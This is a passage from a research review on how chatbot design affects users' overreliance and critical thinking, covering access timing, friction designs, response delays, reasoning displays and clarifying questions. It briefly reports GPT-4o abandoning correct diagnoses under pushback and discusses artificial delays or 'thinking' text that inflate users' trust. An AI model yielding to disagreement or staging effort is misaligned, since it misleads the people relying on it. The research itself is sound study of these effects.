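But a chatbot's willingness to back down is useful only if it depends on who is right. In a study by Lopez and colleagues, simulated doctors challenged the models' diagnoses. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis every time a doctor argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when a doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up right diagnoses only 6% to 7% of the time, but accepted valid corrections only 26% to 28% of the time. Doctors who want to discuss a case with a chatbot can still record its independent answer and their own first, to see later whether the chatbot changed its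 answer because of new evidence or only because they disagreed.

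## Limiting a chatbot during a writing task

Most of the experiments so far used short questions, which the AI answered once each. Someone writing a longer piece can consult a chatbot many times, before and after forming a view. Designers can therefore limit when the chatbot is available or what it provides in each reply.

### Early, late or constant access

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people in the United States to imagine they were on a city council. A company had contaminated the town's water and proposed a deal under which the city would drop its lawsuits and give up future claims. Participants used seven documents to decide whether to accept the deal and to write an essay explaining why. The documents included a map of the contamination, a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs and a campaign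 group's pamphlet. Some favoured the deal and others opposed it, and not all were relevant or trustworthy.

Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot study with no time limit, people took about 20. The researchers randomly gave them one of four kinds of access to a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and had all the documents loaded:

- early (only the first third of the time)
- continuous
- late (only the final third)
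- none

Essays earned a point for each valid argument on a fixed list, each document cited and each comment on how far to trust a source. They lost a point for each invented claim, writing error or repetition. A language model scored the essays. In a sample of 100 participants, it agreed with a human scorer 94.7% of the time about whether an essay contained a given argument. Participants later summarised the documents from memory, for up to 7 points.

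| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Continuous | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late, but with 30 minutes, those who started without it scored about a point higher.

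The reversal comes from how people used the extra 20 minutes. Scores rose by 3.91 points in the late-access group and 3.01 in the group with no chatbot, but by only 1.22 with continuous access and 0.71 with early access. A chatbot quickly supplies enough material for a passable essay, and people who started with one seem to have added little to that material. People who started alone needed time to read. In the 10-minute version, late access began with just over three minutes left, and 38% of that group used the chatbot little or not at all.

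The finding that the value of extra time depended on when people had the chatbot is well supported, but each half of the reversal is less certain. With 10 minutes, the groups with early or continuous access scored significantly higher than the group with late access, but not significantly higher than the group without a chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in essay score. When the 30-minute groups are pooled, the two that began alone scored about 1.2 points higher than the two that began with the chatbot, or 2.8 times the standard error, so starting with the chatbot probably did lower scores. But this is a rough calculation and was not a planned comparison.

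Recall differed between groups only when people had 30 minutes. In that condition, people with continuous access to the chatbot remembered significantly less than those with no chatbot, while the difference for people with early access narrowly missed significance. Recall was low in every group, and even the best group averaged only 3 out of 7 points.

Participants hardly noticed these effects. Their later ratings of their own critical thinking did not differ significantly with chatbot access, though people who had 30 minutes rated themselves somewhat higher than those who had 10. Users therefore can't rely on their own impressions to recognize that they opened the chatbot too soon.

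### Did early answers narrow the search?

Zhi and colleagues suggest that people who got early answers anchored on them and explored less. If so, we would expect these people to have opened fewer documents and found fewer arguments themselves.

Given 30 minutes, people with continuous chatbot access consulted an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people with no chatbot. A chatbot that summarises documents makes opening them less necessary, so this difference could reflect a different way of reading. The poorer recall suggests that people did take in less, but chatbot access made no significant difference to how well they judged true and false statements about the documents.

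The researchers also counted the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not mentioned to its author. The extra 20 minutes added 2.10 of these arguments with no chatbot and 1.80 with late access, but only 0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access.

Part of this gap comes from the measure, which stops counting an argument as the user's own once the chatbot mentions it, even if the user also found it in a document. With no chatbot, every argument counts as the user's own. Among people who had 30 minutes, the chatbot gave those with continuous access 6.73 valid arguments on average and those with late access 3.65.

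Counting the total number of arguments avoids this problem. With 30 minutes, essays contained 4.56 arguments with early access and 4.42 with continuous access, compared with 5.25 with late access and 5.12 with none. These differences are in the same direction but smaller, and none is significant. Still, people with continuous access used fewer arguments than the chatbot alone had given them, so they didn't stop for lack of material.

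The early and late groups offer the cleanest comparison. When given 30 minutes, both had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked alone for 20, and only the order differed. The early group, which started with the chatbot, wrote essays that scored 1.26 points lower. This fits anchoring, although the difference is not statistically significant by itself.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) adds some support from another writing experiment. Writers were more likely to include a topic in their final essay if an AI had suggested it, even after the analysis controlled for text they had accepted directly.

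Together, these results make it likely that using the chatbot early narrowed people's search. They don't directly show premature commitment, because Zhi and colleagues did not record when participants made up their minds.

Late access, by contrast, broadened some people's arguments. One-sidedness was the difference between the number of arguments for the deal and the number against it. Among people given 30 minutes, it averaged 3.42 with late access and 4.41 with no chatbot, though both groups made about the same number of arguments. Fifteen of the 48 people in the late group became more balanced after they gained access to the chatbot. Eight of these had argued only against the deal, and they added about two arguments in its favour that the chatbot had also raised. One had finished a draft before asking for pros and cons. These people still considered the other side after writing down a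 conclusion, though adding a counter-argument is easier than changing one's mind.

Two earlier studies also support starting alone. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) found in *Math Education with Large Language Models* that a model's explanations helped learners most if they had tried the problems first. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Timing Matters* that people who listed their own ideas before using GPT-4 ended up with ideas less like the model's.

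The benefit of limiting a chatbot may also appear only later. In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) gave 196 students a creative task. Students who used ChatGPT freely did best, while those who had to produce their own ideas before using it did no better than students without ChatGPT. Everyone then did a second task unaided, and the students who had produced their own ideas first were the most creative group.

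### Six ways to restrict a reply

Instead of closing the chatbot for part of a task, a designer can leave it open and make each exchange more demanding. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, reviewed 24 papers on technology that deliberately interrupts its users, from social media to programming tools. They sorted most of the 73 designs they found into three mechanisms, and built two chatbots for each:

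- **Eliciting a contribution**, so that users put in more of their own thinking. One chatbot required a prompt of at least 20 words and kept its reply to about half the prompt's length. The other had users draft their own reply first, then commented on the draft and built on it.
- **Restricting access** to a reply that already exists. One chatbot blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once, which took both hands. The other showed its reply for 15 seconds each time the user moved a slider, and blocked copying.
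- **Reshaping the output**, so that users have to do more with it. One chatbot gave one sentence at a time. The other only asked questions that challenged the user's reasoning. If someone asked it which flat to rent, it might reply, "Have you considered how often you will go to the office?"

Twenty-four people tried all six, as well as an ordinary chatbot and writing alone. Each time, they wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words on a topic such as nuclear power or universal basic income. They rated the workload and their sense of ownership, meaning how much the text felt like their own. After an interview and some arithmetic, they tried to recall what they had written.

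With the ordinary chatbot, people took 3.15 minutes, rated their ownership at 2.00 out of 5 and recalled 38% of their text. The table shows how much each alternative added to these figures and to the average workload rating.

| Design | Workload | Minutes | Ownership | Recall (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long prompt, short reply | +5.7 | +3.4 | +1.92 | +23 |
| Own draft first | +2.1 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.04 | +7 (not significant) |
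| Hold keys to read | +4.6 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.00 | +23 |
| 15 seconds to read | +5.7 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.21 | +29 |
| One sentence at a time | +4.6 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.38 | +21 |
| Questions only | +5.6 | +3.0 | +2.25 | +40 |
| Writing alone | +3.4 | +1.3 | +2.71 | +50 |

All six designs made people feel more ownership, and five helped them remember what they had written. However, writing alone did better on both counts and took less time than any of the six. It also felt like less work than all of them except drafting first. For a paragraph this short, someone who wants to remember the text and feel that it is theirs would do better to write without the chatbot. A restricted chatbot might be more worthwhile in longer tasks, where it could save more work. Chen and Gero didn't score the quality of the paragraphs, so they may have missed other benefits.

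Writing with the chatbot that only asked questions came closest to writing alone, probably because users had to compose every sentence themselves. This chatbot suited people who had not yet formed a view. One participant who already knew what to argue wanted supporting information and found the questions frustrating.

Of the six, drafting first is closest to the cognitive forcing designs that have people decide before they see a single recommendation. It added the least work, but it was the only one that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that after users gave their own idea, the chatbot could still turn it into finished prose for them to adopt. With only 24 participants, the researchers could also have missed a modest improvement.

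Neither of the designs that restricted access let people easily copy the reply, so their effect on recall may come from people having to rephrase it rather than from the limited viewing. The designs also distracted people. One participant became preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas.

Some participants got around the restrictions. One padded prompts with strings of single letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier. When the chatbot replied in single sentences, some asked for the essay piece by piece, first the thesis, then a claim, then evidence. Participants sent this version about six prompts on average, compared with two for the ordinary chatbot. The extra prompting may have been productive, since participants had to assemble the answer themselves. After using this version, all of them could pick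 a sentence they had written from four options, compared with 63% after using the ordinary chatbot.

### Why long delays were left out

Chen and Gero also tried hiding each reply until after a long wait. They took the idea from apps that help people stay off their phones, such as Forest, in which a virtual tree has to finish growing before a session ends. A long wait makes sense when the aim is to discourage use, but they thought that in a chat of short, quick exchanges it would seem disproportionate and feel like a punishment. They dropped the idea before the experiment, so their results don't show whether long delays work or how response latency affects what people think of an answer.

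A delay can also discourage short prompts. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), Joshi and Vogel made people hold down the send button for a while if their prompt was short. People soon wrote longer prompts, probably to avoid the wait. In the paper's other experiments, longer prompts gave people more control over the chatbot's text and a stronger sense of ownership.

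### Why ownership says little about overreliance

Chen and Gero's experiment can't show whether any of the six designs reduces overreliance, because they chose topics that required no outside facts and did not score the chatbot's replies as right or wrong. A participant who ignored a reply and wrote alone may have avoided a mistake or missed a good point. Higher ownership and better recall don't establish that a design reduced overreliance, because people can feel that a bad argument is their own and can remember a false claim.

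### Separating the wait from the work

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a delay and also measured how well people could spot errors. They asked 398 people to write at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had two modes. A tutoring mode guided the writer, and a standard mode wrote text on request. The experiment compared four conditions:

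- no AI
- standard mode from the start
- tutoring mode first, with standard mode unlocked once the draft contained a position and a supporting claim
- tutoring mode first, with standard mode unlocked on a timer, after as long as it had taken someone in the previous group

Participants then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

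| | No AI | Standard from the start | Unlocked by own work | Unlocked by timer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

Holding back the standard mode led people to write for longer and copy less, regardless of how it unlocked. It did not make them significantly better at telling sound passages from flawed ones, and accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every condition. Unlike in Chen and Gero's study, the restrictions didn't significantly change how comfortable people would be publishing the essay under their own name.

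People who unlocked the standard mode through their own work judged the passages about three minutes faster than those with the timer, with no significant loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues suggest that thinking about the topic early made the later checking easier. But people with no AI did all the thinking themselves and still took 21 minutes, so early effort can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison with the timer is also weaker than it looks. Su and colleagues recruited the timer group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without ever unlocking the standard mode, 14 of them because of a software fault. Only about half of those who unlocked it used it. The tutoring mode may therefore explain much of what the two groups have in common. Because the tutoring mode was available throughout, the experiment doesn't show what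 people would do if they had to wait without a chatbot.

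## How response time changes the way users judge an answer

Response latency, the time between sending a prompt and seeing the first word of the reply, may affect what users think of the answer. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* by making people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

### Waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

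The 240 participants were US adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each did three short tasks with GPT-4o and had the same wait before every reply. About half did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who was thinking of leaving marketing to become an artist. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor. After the first word, the text always appeared at the same speed.

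The length of the wait did not significantly affect how often people sent prompts or copied and pasted text. The type of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.20 prompts for creation tasks and 5.14 for advice tasks.

Participants then rated the answers on seven qualities, from 1 to 7. The average rating for thoughtfulness was significantly higher after waits of 9 seconds (6.09, p = 0.008) and 20 seconds (6.11, p = 0.040) than after 2 seconds (5.76). For usefulness, only the 2-second and 9-second groups differed significantly (6.19 and 6.44, p = 0.021). The wait had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, or on whether the answers met expectations.

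These effects are small. The wait explained about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness ratings and 3% in usefulness ratings. With seven ratings, there is also a fair chance that at least one would differ by luck. A strict correction for this would require an overall p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.0071. Thoughtfulness (0.007) is right at this limit, and usefulness (0.028) is above it.

### What users thought the wait meant

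The share of people who noticed a delay rose from 27% at 2 seconds to 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. Tan and colleagues asked these 140 people how the delay had affected them and sorted their comments into themes, with some comments fitting more than one.

| Comment | Share of the 140 |
| --- | --- |
| The delay had little or no effect | 45% |
| The AI was thinking or processing | 31% |
| The wait was fine if the answer was good | 14% |
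| Something might be wrong with the system | 14% |
| They changed how they prompted | 9% |
| They felt frustrated, anxious or distracted | 7% |
| They used the time to think or plan | 4% |

Frustration and worries about reliability became more common as waits got longer. One person in the 20-second group wondered "if my internet cut off", and another sent fewer prompts out of annoyance.

The second theme could explain the ratings, since people who believe the AI is deliberating may expect a more thoughtful answer and then see one. However, the researchers did not report whether the people who made this comment gave the higher ratings.

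The last theme is using the wait to reflect. Only five people, all in the 9-second group, said they had done this, which is discouraging for designers who hope a wait will prompt reflection. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people who waited 30 seconds had a photograph and a list of ingredients to work on. Someone waiting for a chatbot to write a slogan could think of their own, but nothing on the screen encourages it, so the wait mainly signals the chatbot's effort. Tan and colleagues suggest filling the wait with a question such as "What would you expect the answer to include?", but they have not tested this.

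### Why the higher rating is unearned

The researchers chose the delays, so a longer wait did not indicate a better or worse answer. GPT-4o wrote each answer live, so the groups did not see identical text. But the researchers randomly assigned participants to the delays and used the same model for everyone, so the difference in ratings is unlikely to reflect a real difference in quality. The longer waits may have made answers look better than they were, or the 2-second wait may have made them look worse. Nobody scored the answers independently, so the experiment can't show which group judged them more accurately.

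The study does not show that waiting causes overreliance. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly, and the tasks had no wrong answers for people to accept or reject. The researchers did not record whether anyone checked facts. A user might find an answer more thoughtful and still check it just as carefully.

Outside the laboratory, people may have good reason to associate waiting with quality, because many chatbots offer a slower mode that spends more computation on each answer. Artificial delays would make this clue less reliable. Suppose an assistant thinks at length about half of its answers and gets 90% of them right, and it answers the rest quickly and gets 70% right. A user who has noticed the pattern can concentrate on checking the quick answers. If the developer then delays half of the quick answers for show, the share of slow answers that are right falls to

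(0.50 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.70) / 0.75 = 0.83.

If the developer delays all the quick answers, every answer is slow and 80% are right. Speed then no longer helps the user decide which ones to check.

### Slow answers and instant answers in ordinary use

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied waiting on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. When a provider was busy, its model's answers took longer for reasons unrelated to their content. The researchers used these slowdowns to estimate the effect of response time separately from that of content.

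Slower answers won no detectable extra votes. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling the response time ran from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. But each doubling made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, which 23% of them did overall. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were close to a minute or longer. Slower replies also made people less likely to continue in a collection of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from everyday use.

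The votes do not contradict the laboratory result. The website showed the two answers only after both models had started writing, so visitors waited the same time for the first word of each. Visitors could therefore favor an answer because it took longer to finish, but not because it started later.

From March 2026, the website sometimes reused a stored answer when someone repeated an earlier prompt. Stored answers appeared all at once, typically in 0.3 seconds, while new ones appeared gradually over about 4 seconds. Chen and colleagues found 265 answers with votes in both forms. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to label the instant version incorrect.

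This is a clear failure of calibration, because the answers had the same wording and so the same accuracy. The reason is less clear. Instant text may look as if little work went into it, or gradual text may be easier to follow. Voters may also have picked the label to justify a preference they already had. Most prompts came from a small set that many visitors repeated, such as a question about the capital of France, so the effect may differ for personal advice.

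### Older chatbots and spoken conversations

Research on chatbot delays began before language models became popular, and its results conflict. *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and describes one study in which delayed replies increased satisfaction and another in which they made a chatbot less likeable. Companies also disagreed about delays. Lufthansa, for example, slowed down its chatbot, Mildred, after customers complained that it answered unnaturally fast.

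Gnewuch and colleagues thought users' experience with chatbots might explain the conflict. In their laboratory experiment with 202 people, a delay increased the sense of human contact among people who had never used a chatbot but reduced it among those who had. Novices may expect a chatbot to reply at a human pace, whereas experienced users expect it to reply quickly.

All of Tan and colleagues' participants would count as experienced, yet they rated answers as more thoughtful after a longer wait. People may expect different things from language models than from the simpler chatbots that came before them. A delay could also reduce the sense of human contact while making an answer seem more thoughtful.

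A similar split appears in *Hear You in Silence* (2026), which tested an agent that timed its pauses to suit the conversation. When people discussed their careers with it, the pauses increased affective trust, which is based on feelings such as being cared for, but not cognitive trust, which concerns competence and accuracy. Participants took the silence as a sign of effort and care.

Slow replies can also lower users' opinion of an assistant. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people talked to virtual reality characters that took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to reply. Longer delays made people think less of the characters, and waits over 4 seconds were harder to bear. Natural conversational fillers helped somewhat, but artificial signs that the system was busy did not.

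### Showing the AI's "thinking"

Many chatbots now fill the wait with text about what they are doing, some of which gives users nothing to check. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, showed people a "thinking" pane for five seconds before a chatbot gave advice about a habit or a difficult feeling. The text stated an intention, such as to provide expert guidance based on evidence. People saw the chatbot as competent and trustworthy when the text stressed expertise, and as warm and caring when it stressed emotional support. Without the pane, they felt the chatbot was making little effort. The chatbot had the same instructions for writing its advice in every version, so a stated intention was enough to change how competent it seemed.

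Step-by-step reasoning gives users more to check. In an experiment in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each saw a model's answers to six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with a rationale that explained the steps behind it. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate error. Some also ended with a statement that the model was certain or uncertain about its reasoning.

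| | Accepted the answer | Confidence in the decision (1–7) | Trust in the information (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct rationale | 94% | 5.77 | 4.09 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 5.47 | 3.81 |
| "Certain" sentence | 96% | 5.96 | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 5.59 | 3.97 |
| "Uncertain" sentence | 84% | 5.31 | 3.75 |

People responded at least as much to a sentence unrelated to the quality of the reasoning as they did to errors in it. Someone who reads the steps can catch a mistake, but a confident tone may also reassure them.

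Catching a mistake in the reasoning doesn't always lead to a better decision. In the Miami example, the rationale wrongly places the city in California, but the answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, is correct. A person who rejected that answer because of the error would be underrelying. Every version included a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether people do better with one than without.

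It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or at the click of a button. This is weak evidence about timing because each version had only about 23 participants and the delay applied to the rationale, not the answer.

### Progress reports from an in-car assistant

Assistants that carry out several steps can report results as they go. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 people in a mock-up of a car. Participants gave a voice assistant tasks that took 26 or 45 seconds, such as planning a route to someone whose address was in an email. One version said it was planning and then stayed silent until it had finished. The other reported a step or a result every five seconds, for example that it had found the address.

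Both versions finished at the same time, but on 7-point scales participants rated the one with progress reports about 1.2 points faster and trusted it about 0.3 points more (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.60). They also found the tasks slightly less demanding with it. The replies followed a fixed script, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust would match the accuracy of a real assistant.

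These reports at least give users a chance to find errors. A driver who hears that the assistant has chosen the wrong contact can stop it before it plans the route. The driver couldn't do this if the assistant stayed silent or only promised expert guidance. In interviews, participants wanted fewer details once the assistant had proved reliable, but more for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests.

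### Is an artificial delay deceptive?

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberate delay can mislead users. Users can't see how long a system needed, so they may mistake a deliberate pause for reasoning. The researchers worry that people who know little about a subject would be most likely to trust a slow answer too much. They recommend explaining any delay meant to influence how users interpret an answer, or giving users control over it.

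Designers sometimes defend small deceptions by arguing that they benefit the user. According to Tan and colleagues, whether such a deception is acceptable depends partly on whether an honest alternative exists. There usually is one when a pause is meant to encourage reflection. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, the pause that reduced overreliance came with an open request to consider the AI's answer carefully. A pause meant only to make an answer look considered would probably stop working if users could see that the answer had been ready before it appeared.

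Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test a similar idea with text that appears gradually. Half of the readers would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If gradual text then lost its advantage among those readers, that would mean people had been giving it credit for effort. If the advantage remained, gradual text may simply be easier to read.

Tan and colleagues argue that designers should match the delay to the task instead of always minimising it. A writing or research assistant might pause briefly even when it could answer faster, but in healthcare or finance even a short artificial wait could be dangerous. They also suggest that a system could infer what the user is trying to do and adjust its pace.

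The effect of the wait did not differ significantly between creation and advice, so the results offer little support for treating the two differently. The argument for doing so rests mainly on participants' comments. For example, few people who waited 20 seconds for advice said a good answer made the wait worthwhile. The 9-second wait raised ratings, but nobody measured whether it led to better work.

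Chen and colleagues advise against adding delay to make answers seem thoughtful, because users may ask fewer follow-up questions. Some of the users who didn't follow up may have had what they needed. But when an assistant has answered prematurely, the next message is often the user's first chance to supply the missing information. For example, a user who gives up after a slow recommendation of Mill Road doesn't get to mention the budget.

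## Clarifying questions before the answer

If an assistant asks about the budget before it recommends a flat, the user doesn't have to correct it afterwards. The question should improve the answer, but it may also change how carefully the user reads the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people, who made everyday decisions with an assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared.

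### Choosing a smart lock

Each participant did three of six tasks, such as choosing earbuds, planning a trip to New York or buying a first car. One task was to choose a smart lock and arrange for a neighbour to get in and look after the cat. The task had three parts, each with a requirement and a preference. The request to the assistant included the requirements but not the preferences.

| Part | Stated requirement | Unstated preference |
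| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock | The quoted setup includes a keypad | Replace the deadbolt, or keep it and have an extra box inside the door |
| Installation | Within one week | Fit the lock yourself, or pay someone |
| Neighbour's access | Works for all eleven daily visits | Keep the code active throughout, or approve each visit |

The assistant asked half of the participants about two of their three preferences before answering, and asked the other half nothing. Everyone then watched about ten seconds of simulated searching before the answer appeared, with one paragraph for each part. Each paragraph followed the participant's choice if the assistant had asked about that part. Otherwise, software picked one of the two options at random.

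Each participant saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, someone who had chosen to fit the lock themselves might read that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. That answer follows their choice but misses the one-week deadline. The requirements stayed on screen beside the chat, so accepting such an answer is a clear case of premature commitment.

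These faults were still easy to miss. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, and only one spotted a false statement of fact that they could have caught by checking a source. The main experiment therefore used only broken requirements.

After reading each answer, participants either said they would use it unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a follow-up request.

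### Less reading, more acceptance

| | No questions | Two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% (not significant) |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% (not significant) |
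| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Participants who had answered clarifying questions spent about 26 seconds less reading the answer. The drop was similar for correct answers (from 75.5 to 53.3 seconds), so the difference wasn't just because the other participants spent longer puzzling over faults. However, the researchers started timing when the answer arrived, so these figures exclude the time spent on the questions. Participants who answered questions had already thought about two of the three parts and may have needed less time to follow the answer.

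Acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct and faulty answers, which suggests that participants became more willing to accept any answer, more than that they became worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. Part of the rise was justified, because the answers fit participants' preferences better. Without questions, software chose all three options at random, so on average 1.5 of the three paragraphs went against what the participant would have picked. With two questions, the average was 0.5. Requests to change something as a matter of taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%.

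The better fit also makes the figures for faulty answers harder to interpret. A participant who asks for a different installer hasn't accepted the answer unchanged, even if they never noticed the missed deadline. Without questions, participants named the fault in 38% of faulty answers and asked only about other things in another 23%. With questions, these shares fell to 30% and about 18%. Acceptance therefore rose by 13 points, roughly 8 of them because participants named the fault less often, and that drop could be due to chance.

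The setting may have made people either more or less careful than usual. They had instructions to compare each answer with the requirements, which many users wouldn't do unprompted. But the requirements belonged to an imaginary person, and someone who really was leaving in a week would be more likely to remember the deadline.

### Faults in the parts the assistant had asked about

The clearest evidence that questions affect checking comes from within the group that answered them. Each person was shown one fault in a part the assistant had asked about and one in a part it hadn't. Every fault appeared equally often in both kinds of part, so the difference can't come from some faults being harder to spot.

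| | No questions | Questions, fault in a part asked about | Questions, fault in a part not asked about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Later said they had noticed it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

Within the question group, the first three differences are statistically significant. Taste explains little of the gap in acceptance. Participants wrote a request for 57% of answers with a fault in a part the assistant had not asked about, compared with 40% when it had asked about that part. Requests that named the fault account for 14 points of that 17-point gap.

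Participants caught faults in parts the assistant hadn't asked about about as often as people who had answered no questions, even though they read for less time. Nearly all the extra faults they accepted were in parts the assistant had asked about. They also read for about the same time wherever the fault was. This suggests that the questions changed which parts people examined closely, and that the shorter reading time did little harm by itself. With only 90 answers in each of the last two columns, though, a modest effect of reading time could have gone undetected.

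The results went against the opposite possibility that Zheng and colleagues had considered, that a question about installation would draw attention to every aspect of it, including the deadline.

It isn't clear whether people overlooked these faults or noticed them and accepted them. Even when participants said they had noticed a fault, they kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. The gap between noticing a fault and naming it was also wider in the parts the assistant had asked about (14 points, compared with 6 elsewhere). However, the researchers explained the faults before asking what people had noticed, so some may have remembered noticing more than they did.

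### A sense of being understood

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations, one based on the conversation and one on the answer. The first draws on conversational grounding, the process by which speakers establish that they understand each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate it with a real conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and says no only after he confirms. He hasn't succeeded in asking his question until she has checked what he meant.

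According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence that they've been understood rather than assuming it from silence. That evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention or a reply that fits what they said. People also try to keep their joint effort low, so they move on once they believe they understand each other well enough for their current purposes.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) argues that a language model should establish common ground before it responds, because the user has information about the task that the model lacks. It counts clarification as one way to do so.

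In the lock task, the assistant asks who should fit the lock, the participant says they'll do it themselves, and the answer describes how. That is good evidence that the assistant has understood the choice, but not that the plan meets the deadline. A user may still feel that installation is settled. The same could happen with the flats. Suppose the user says they have to move by 1 June, and the assistant asks what they can afford, then recommends Park Street as comfortably under £1,100. The user may not notice that the flat is available only from 15 June.

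This would matter because, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefits. A user who thinks installation is settled will see little chance of finding an error there, and so little reason to look.

The questionnaire results fit this explanation. People who had answered questions felt the assistant understood them better and reported having fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of. Their scores on a general trust scale did not differ significantly from the other group's, but when asked directly, 81% of them agreed at least slightly that the questions had made them trust the final answer more. People can therefore come to trust a particular answer more without their trust in the assistant changing much.

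Lee and See call this kind of trust specific. Here it was misplaced, because faults were just as common in the parts the assistant had asked about as in the rest. Participants had no way to know that, and with a real assistant they might reasonably expect fewer mistakes in those parts.

In a study of older recommendation software, *Persuasion in Recommender Systems*, Gretzel and Fesenmaier (2006) found that features of the questioning, such as its relevance, length and the effort it took, influenced how well people thought a recommendation fitted them. They did not study whether people caught mistakes.

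### The better fit of the answer

The other explanation is that people read an answer less critically when it gives them what they want. A participant who would like to fit the lock themselves would readily accept a paragraph about doing that, but would look harder at one about paying a locksmith.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because participants who were asked a question always got a paragraph fitted to their answer, while the rest got one chosen at random. Some of the random paragraphs must have matched people's preferences by luck, but the researchers didn't record which.

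Two further groups would help. In one, the assistant would ask its questions but then choose the options at random. If the sense of being understood matters most, people in this group should still check less, although they may feel ignored once they see the answer. In the other, the assistant would ask nothing and use preferences that participants gave in a survey days earlier. If fit matters most, this group should check less.

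Zheng and colleagues think both explanations apply. They suggest that fit explains much of where the extra acceptance occurred, while the sense of being understood explains why people put less effort into the whole answer. They argue that fit alone would not make people feel less need to double-check. That argument is weak, because if two of an answer's three parts suit someone, the third could easily seem more reliable too.

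Other experiments have varied personalisation without adding questions to the conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Everyone filled in a long survey about themselves beforehand. The chatbot used the survey answers with one group, summaries of earlier conversations with a second, and neither with a third.

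On the last day, participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Neither form of personalisation led people to accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had remembered earlier conversations accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average, but the researchers did not correct this result for multiple tests. The findings count against the idea that personalisation makes people generally less critical of an AI. They are less informative about the lock task, in which people judged the paragraph that followed their choice.

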